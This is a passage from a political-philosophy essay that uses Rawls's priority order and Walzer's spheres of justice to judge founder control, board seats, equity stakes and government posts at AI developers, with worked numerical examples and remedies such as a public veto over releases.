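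The companies choose these auditors, who report under the accord to a committee of the company's board. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Without such rules, a firm could help design a company's controls and then certify them. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so stricter rules might bring her business, but the history of financial auditing supports her concern. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms.

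The board committees may be the weaker safeguard. At SpaceX, Musk's shares let him elect most of the directors who would be eligible for the company's independent committee. But the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can already halt a release, so an auditor's findings there would reach people who can act on them.

### An official who owns shares in a developer

Suppose an official holds $100 million of stock in a developer worth $1 trillion and must decide whether to block a new model. Blocking it would reduce the company's value by 1 percent, or $10 billion, but would spare each of 340 million residents an expected loss of $50, for a total of $17 billion. The public would gain from the block, but the official would lose $1 million and gain $50.

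She might block it anyway. The injustice does not depend on proving her corrupt, because a shareholder who also regulates can protect her wealth in a way other citizens cannot. Her stake would be permissible as property and her appointment might have been fully open, so the objection rests on the fair value of the political liberties.

American law makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part in a matter that affects their own finances, unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies. One exemption covers holdings of up to $15,000 in listed shares. In the example, an official with $15,000 of stock would lose $150.

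David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar". In 2025 he received conflict-of-interest waivers on the ground that his remaining interests were too small to compromise him. Ruberry lists him as a member of the new task force. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, argues that he steered policy to the industry's benefit while holding extensive AI investments. He might well have favoured light regulation even without those investments, but citizens cannot check that. Because his job covered the whole industry, he could hardly have recused himself from every decision that affected it.

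Selling the shares is the better remedy for such a broad post. Ian Hogarth had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic, before he became chair in 2023 of the British taskforce that grew into the AI Security Institute. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models, the general-purpose systems that the taskforce would examine. A rule like this may put off some wealthy candidates, but it does not make the post harder for able people from poor families to get.

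### A state that owns shares in a developer

A government that took a public stake in developers would face a milder version of the same conflict. If it owned 10 percent of the company in the example, blocking the model would cost the Treasury $1 billion and spare residents $17 billion in harm. A government that weighed both amounts would still block the model, because the public would own the stake and also bear the harm.

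The government's stake changes the decision when most of the harm falls abroad. If only 5 percent of it fell on the country's own residents, blocking the model would spare them $850 million, which is less than the Treasury would lose. A government concerned only with its own residents would then allow the release, though it would have blocked the model if it owned no shares. The finance ministry might also press for approval simply because it tracks dividends while another agency tracks cyberattacks. The stake would give the state a reason to treat the company's rivals more harshly.

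Separating the owner from the regulator helps the regulator act independently. In September 2017 France's nuclear safety authority ordered EDF, an electricity company more than four-fifths owned by the French state, to shut four reactors at Tricastin because an earthquake could breach a canal embankment beside them. Members of the authority served six-year terms that could not be renewed, so they had little to gain from pleasing the government.

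Edmundson's publicly owned AI developers would need a regulator of this kind, and he might object to how closely it would resemble the examination board. Parliament can limit the damage by keeping the power to change the regulator's rules and question its members in public, and by giving ministers no power to order it to approve a particular model.

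## Deciding when a position fits more than one category

An official who owns shares in a company she regulates can sell them and keep her post. Elon Musk cannot separate his roles at SpaceX so easily, because his ten-vote shares are property that also keeps him in his job as chief executive and lets him choose most of the directors who oversee the company's AI models. All three tests apply to the same shares, but they suggest different remedies. A legislature might tax the shares, open the chief executive's job to competition, or give a public body the last word on releases. It needs a rule for deciding which remedy comes first and whether one makes the others unnecessary.

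### Four ways to combine the results

Rawls's principles are standards for judging the law, so the law's own labels can't settle how to apply them. Following legal title would be the simplest rule. We would judge whatever company law calls a share as property and whatever it calls a directorship as an office. People could predict the result, which is an advantage, but a good lawyer could change the verdict without changing anybody's power. For example, Anthropic's founders have their majority through a special share, but a charter could give them much the same control through board seats with extra votes.

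The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economic Democracy* reports a deeper objection by the philosopher Christopher McMahon. Someone who lends friends a car doesn't gain full authority over everything they do, so owning a thing cannot by itself explain authority over the people who use it. Legal title is a poor guide to power over other people, though it does show who may sell a share or collect its dividends. Those rights are nearly all that a stake without votes, such as Amazon's in Anthropic, gives its owner.

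A legislature could instead apply the strictest principle to the whole position whenever any of its powers counted as political, but this would go too far. It would stop people from hiding a political power inside an ordinary job, because the whole position would have to satisfy the fair value of the political liberties. But OpenAI's chief executive decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so citizens of every class would need a roughly equal chance to influence or hold a job that consists mostly of hiring, budgets and products. The same would apply to the editor of a large newspaper. Enforcing this would restrict freedom of association and of the press, which the first principle also protects. A position that met the strictest principle could also still fail the others, since voters could elect a chief executive who then hired only her friends.

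Dividing the position avoids this problem, because each power has to meet only the principle that fits it. This works well when a holder can give up one power and keep the rest. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, could sell its ordinary stock and still appoint the company's directors. Dividing works badly when powers reinforce each other. Suppose one person owns the largest stake in a developer, another runs it, and a third advises the president on AI. Each arrangement might be acceptable. But if one person has all three roles, she can use her access to the president to protect the company and use the company's profits to help the president's party. Someone who judged each role separately would miss this danger.

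Rawls's priority order tells us what to do first. He compared it to a series of constrained maximum problems, in which we pursue each principle as far as possible without giving up anything the earlier ones require. A legislature choosing a law on the control of AI developers would go through three steps:

1. Reject any law under which control of a developer defeats political equality.
2. Among the laws that are left, keep those that open positions to fair competition.
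3. Among those, choose the one under which the least advantaged do best.

Suppose that it has four laws to choose from, with invented figures for the income of the poorest group.

| Law | Can a public body stop a release? | Are the top posts open on fair terms? | Yearly income of the poorest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders decide alone | No | No | $31,000 |
| Founders decide, subject to a public veto | Yes | No | $30,600 |
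| Public veto and open posts | Yes | Yes | $30,000 |
| Public veto, open posts and a public share of profits | Yes | Yes | $30,300 |

The difference principle alone would select the law that lets founders decide alone. The priority order selects the public veto with open posts and a share of profits, which leaves the poorest group $700 a year worse off. The poorest might prefer the money, but Rawls argues that a society in reasonably favourable conditions should not trade political equality for it. He accepted that a lexical order "cannot be strictly correct" in general and called it an approximation. It is a good approximation when the loss is $700 a year, but it would be a bad one if the veto led to famine.

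The public veto accounts for $400 of that $700 and the open posts for $300, at least once the public has its share of profits. The $400 is easier to defend than the $300, because Rawls came to doubt that fair opportunity should have strict priority over the difference principle. It seems best to treat political equality as a firm limit, and fair opportunity as a strong consideration that a large enough loss to the poorest could outweigh.

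The most useful rule combines division with the priority order. We first list the powers separately, then check which of them the same person holds, and apply the order to each combination. This does not settle how much power is too much. Rawls thought that inequalities of wealth beyond some limit endanger political liberty, but that finding the limit takes political judgement guided by "theory, good sense, and plain hunch".

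### Walzer and the company town

The American political theorist Michael Walzer proposed keeping principles separate rather than ranking them. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argued that a society distributes different goods for different reasons. As the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin summarised the theory in The New York Review of Books that April, medical care in a society like ours should go to those who need it, honours to those who deserve them, and wealth to those with skill and luck in the market. Walzer accepted that one person might do much better than others within a sphere, but he objected when success in one sphere gave somebody control of another, as when a rich man buys votes. He called a society without such takeovers one of complex equality.

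One of his examples is George Pullman, who made railway carriages and in the 1880s built a town near Chicago for his workers. Pullman's company owned the houses and ran the town. According to the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, it cut hours and wages in the downturn after the Panic of 1893 but left rents the same. A worker who thought his rent was too high had to take it up with the company that paid him. The workers went on strike in 1894, and a boycott of Pullman cars stopped most trains in the West and Midwest for a month, but the strike failed.

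After Pullman died in 1897, the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to give up the town because its charter covered only manufacturing. A broader charter might therefore have let the company keep it. Walzer's objection would apply whatever the charter said, because Pullman had used success in the market to govern people's lives as citizens.

Walzer argued that owning the factory's machines gave Pullman no right to govern the people who worked at them, just as owning the houses gave him no right to govern the tenants. He thought that creating the company with his own energy and money did not give Pullman that right either, because towns have founders and investors too, and nobody thinks this entitles them to rule permanently. The same reasoning applies to AI founders who think that creating a company entitles them to control it.

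In an earlier essay, *Town Meetings & Workers' Control*, published in *Dissent*, Walzer counted 13 arguments for socialism and thought the best one extended the defence of democracy. Mayer (2001), in *Michael Walzer, Industrial Democracy, and Complex Equality*, calls the distribution of power at work the most pervasive injustice Walzer identified, because complex equality would entitle employees to choose their managers.

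Rawls and Walzer agree that money should not buy political power. Thomas uses Walzer's language to explain that Rawls wanted to guarantee the fair value of the political liberties because the very rich carry their economic power into politics by controlling the media, drowning out rival views, funding candidates or running for office themselves. Both philosophers could therefore object to Musk's influence on elections without objecting to his skill at building rockets.

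Walzer and Rawls disagree about wealth even when it stays out of politics. If Musk's fortune could buy him only yachts and houses, Walzer would have little reason to complain about its size, but Rawls would still require that the laws permitting it benefit the least advantaged. Walzer demands more democracy inside companies than Rawls, who left open whether workplaces should be democratic. Rawls derived his standards from what people would agree to under fair conditions, and Walzer derived his from the understandings that members of a society share.

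Dworkin thought Walzer's reliance on shared understandings ruined his theory, because people argue about justice precisely when they have no shared understanding to appeal to. He wrote that money influences American elections mainly by buying television time, and that opponents of spending limits think such limits violate property rights and free speech. The issue therefore belongs to no settled sphere. Walzer had said that a society whose members disagree should provide institutions for expressing and judging their disagreements, but Dworkin found this mysterious.

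His objection is particularly strong for frontier AI, because people have had only a few years to form a common view of what a developer is. Walzer's rule works well for detecting power that has crossed from one area of life into another, including combinations we would miss if we judged each power alone, but it doesn't settle our question of whether releasing a model belongs to the market or to politics.

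### Where the principles conflict

Choosing people for their expertise can give a few of them more political influence than everyone else. John Stuart Mill thought this was sometimes right, and proposed extra votes for educated citizens. Rawls replied that anyone defending such a proposal must show that the people with fewer votes would accept it because it made their other liberties safer. He compared them to passengers who let a ship's captain steer because they think he knows more than they do, and because he wants to arrive safely as much as they do.

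An AI founder might well know more than any official, but it is less clear that she shares the public's interests. If she releases a risky model early, her company gets most of the profit, while people everywhere bear most of the risk.

*Spheres of Justice #12* (2019), a blogger's summary of Walzer's chapter on political power, gives two views of who should hold it: the people who know best how to use it, or those who most directly feel its effects. Walzer favoured the second. He thought a ship's passengers should choose the destination and the risks, and that the captain's skill matters once they have chosen. Applied to AI, engineers would estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, and elected representatives would decide how likely is too likely. Because whoever makes the estimate can influence the decision, representatives would need some experts who don't work for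 the developer.

Workplace democracy faces a similar objection, that employees lack the expertise to govern a firm. *Firms, States, and Democracy* (González-Ricoy, 2014) examines this objection by comparing firms with states. If employees' lack of expertise disqualified them from governing a firm, voters' lack of expertise might disqualify them from governing a country. The comparison also counts against giving a say only to the people who supply the capital, since large taxpayers don't get extra votes. It is a good answer to the view that expertise or investment alone confers a right to rule. But voters choose representatives and do not run ministries, so the comparison supports electing directors more than letting staff or citizens vote on each model.

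Spreading ownership can also conflict with political equality. Suppose a founder owns 30 percent of a developer in which every share has one vote, and a few investment funds own the rest. If she votes all her shares and the funds vote 90 percent of theirs, she casts 32 percent of the votes. The government then buys out the funds and gives their shares to millions of citizens, of whom three in ten vote. The founder now casts 59 percent of the votes and controls the company without buying any shares. The reform makes control less equal even though it spreads wealth more equally. To avoid this, citizens would need an institution to vote on their behalf, such as a fund whose managers they elect.

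Opening a founder's position to competition might give the same power to someone more capable. Rawls's order addresses this by reducing the power first and then opening what is left. Reducing the power first is also more practical, because someone who has won an open contest can say she earned the position, which makes it harder to take away any of its powers later.

But a founder whom nobody can replace might use the power better than the winner of a contest, because she doesn't need to please investors. Rawls discussed older versions of this argument. Edmund Burke thought the ruling families benefited the whole nation by governing wisely, and G. W. F. Hegel thought a landed class would rule well because it depended on neither the state nor profit. Rawls replied that a benefit to everyone was not enough, and that Burke and Hegel would have to show that the people shut out had more opportunities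 as a result. Founders who choose their own successors would have to show the same.

Others defend founder control by pointing to what AI might do for people not yet born. Rawls considered a similar argument by the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought Europe could build up so much capital before the First World War only because wealth was very unequal and the rich invested it instead of spending it. Rawls thought later generations' gains could not justify the hardship of the workers at the time, and that the inequality was defensible only if those workers would have been even worse off without it. By the same reasoning, founders cannot justify their control by promising cures in 2080 if today's poor would do better under some other arrangement.

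Finally, power taken from founders must go to someone else, and the new holder could be worse. Without founder control, large investors might choose SpaceX's directors. If the government took over SpaceX, an administration could use the company's models against its opponents. Rawls allowed small trade-offs among the basic liberties if they made the whole system of liberty more secure. A legislature could apply this idea by giving a public body the power to stop a model release but not to order one. Officials could still use the veto to punish a company they disliked, so the company should be able to appeal to a court.

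### Verdicts on the four positions

The table applies the combined rule to the four positions, and the last column gives the fact that matters most to each verdict.

| Position | Main powers | Best-fitting category | Principle that governs it | Remedy | Fact that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | One vote on major decisions and on who runs the company | Office | Fair equality of opportunity | Publish the criteria and consider outside candidates | The board has the last word on something that the whole public depends on |
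| Founder control | Deciding shareholder votes, choosing some or all directors and, through them, influencing releases | Property, and also political power where no public body can overrule the company | Fair value of the political liberties, then fair opportunity and the difference principle | A public veto over dangerous releases and an end date for the extra votes | A law gives a public body the last word, and governments can easily change supplier |
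| Major equity stake | Dividends and sale value, with few or no votes | Property | Difference principle, with fair value limiting political spending | Taxes on wealth and inheritance, and wider ownership | The holder gains votes, or a contract that lets it direct the company |
| Government post | Legal powers to demand information, impose fines or stop a release | Public office | Fair value, then fair equality of opportunity | Control by elected representatives, open selection and the sale of shares in developers | The state depends on a developer so much that officials cannot use their powers |

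Founder control is the difficult case because the same share in the same company belongs in different categories in Europe, where the Commission can overrule a release, and in the United States, where no public body can. A new law from Congress could change the American classification.

If a public body gains the final say, the extra votes must still satisfy Rawls's second principle. Rawls distinguished an unjust arrangement, in which reducing the privileges of those above the poorest would benefit the poorest, from one that is just but could still be improved.

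Competition makes a developer's refusal of a government request look more like an ordinary decision not to sell, because the government is more likely to find another developer that will agree. Suppose each developer has an even chance of refusing and decides independently. With one developer, the government would get nothing half the time, but with five, all of them would refuse only about 3 percent of the time.

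If each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model, the chance that the public faces one is 10 percent with one developer and 41 percent with five. Real developers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent and the true gap would probably be smaller. Even so, a founder who holds back a dangerous model protects the public less when she has many rivals. One company's charter cannot bind the others, so the limit on releases has to come from a law that covers them all.

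The time a state needs to replace a developer partly determines how much it depends on that developer. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to stop using Claude. If a tax office or an army needed five years to replace its supplier, the supplier could resist almost any regulator in the meantime, and its controllers would have political power whatever the law said. The state should then make it easier to switch suppliers, for instance by keeping a second developer under contract. If that failed, public ownership would be easier to defend. Furendal likewise finds the case for collective ownership strongest when private control of AI concentrates enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

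### Applying the verdicts in an unjust society

Rawls designed his principles for a society where nearly everyone complies with them and the main institutions are just. He later insisted, as Edmundson notes, that even a capitalist welfare state could not satisfy them. The United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX are based, has a smaller welfare state than most rich countries and weak limits on political money. There is a serious case that the classification offers little guidance there.

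One argument for this view is that the United States does not secure the fair value of political liberty, which comes first in the priority order. On a strict reading of that order, neither fair opportunity nor the difference principle would ever apply. It would then make no practical difference whether a founder's share was an office or property.

Unjust institutions also weaken the defences that each category normally offers. Rawls thought that a fair procedure makes its result fair, as in a series of fair bets, whoever wins. But he thought this was true of an economy only if its institutions were just and people actually followed the procedure. In an unjust society, founders cannot show that their voting power is just by pointing out that investors agreed to it. A trustee cannot rely on having won an open competition either, if rich children went to much better schools.

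The most serious argument is that correcting one injustice can make an unjust system worse. Economists call this the problem of the second best, after a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. Rawls accepted that the best available arrangement may contain injustices that compensate for one another. A founder's extra votes might be an example, because a founder whom investors cannot remove could refuse to help a government spy on its critics, while an ordinary board might give in to protect the share price. If courts were slow and the government vindictive, taking away the extra votes might leave citizens less free.

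The economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that knowing Everest is the highest mountain in the world doesn't help anyone decide which of two smaller mountains is higher. Similarly, a description of a perfectly just company law might not help a legislature choose between two flawed bills.

Rawls thought we have a duty to remove the worst injustices first, and that the ranking of his principles helps to identify them. He called this idea "extremely rough" and said that the priority rules would fail in the most tangled cases.

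The sceptical case is much stronger against some uses of the classification than others. Even in an unjust country, we can use the classification to identify what kind of complaint people have and which excuses do not answer it. For example, cheaper services do not justify a founder's power to dominate elections. The classification also supports reforms that are useful whatever other institutions are like, such as publishing the criteria for directors or requiring regulators to sell their shares in developers. But it cannot settle whether Congress should abolish Musk's extra votes next year, because that depends on who would gain the power and how they would use it.

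Rawls imagined city-states that had always killed their prisoners of war and then agreed to enslave them instead. He thought slavery would still be unjust, but that the change might be tolerable as a step away from something worse, provided that society was moving towards a state in which nobody could justify it. Someone who defends founder control as protection against bad investors or a bad government should have to meet the same condition. Neither SpaceX's extra votes nor Anthropic's special share has a fixed end date. A legislature that accepted the defence could set one for both and use the time until then to create a public body able to stop a dangerous release.
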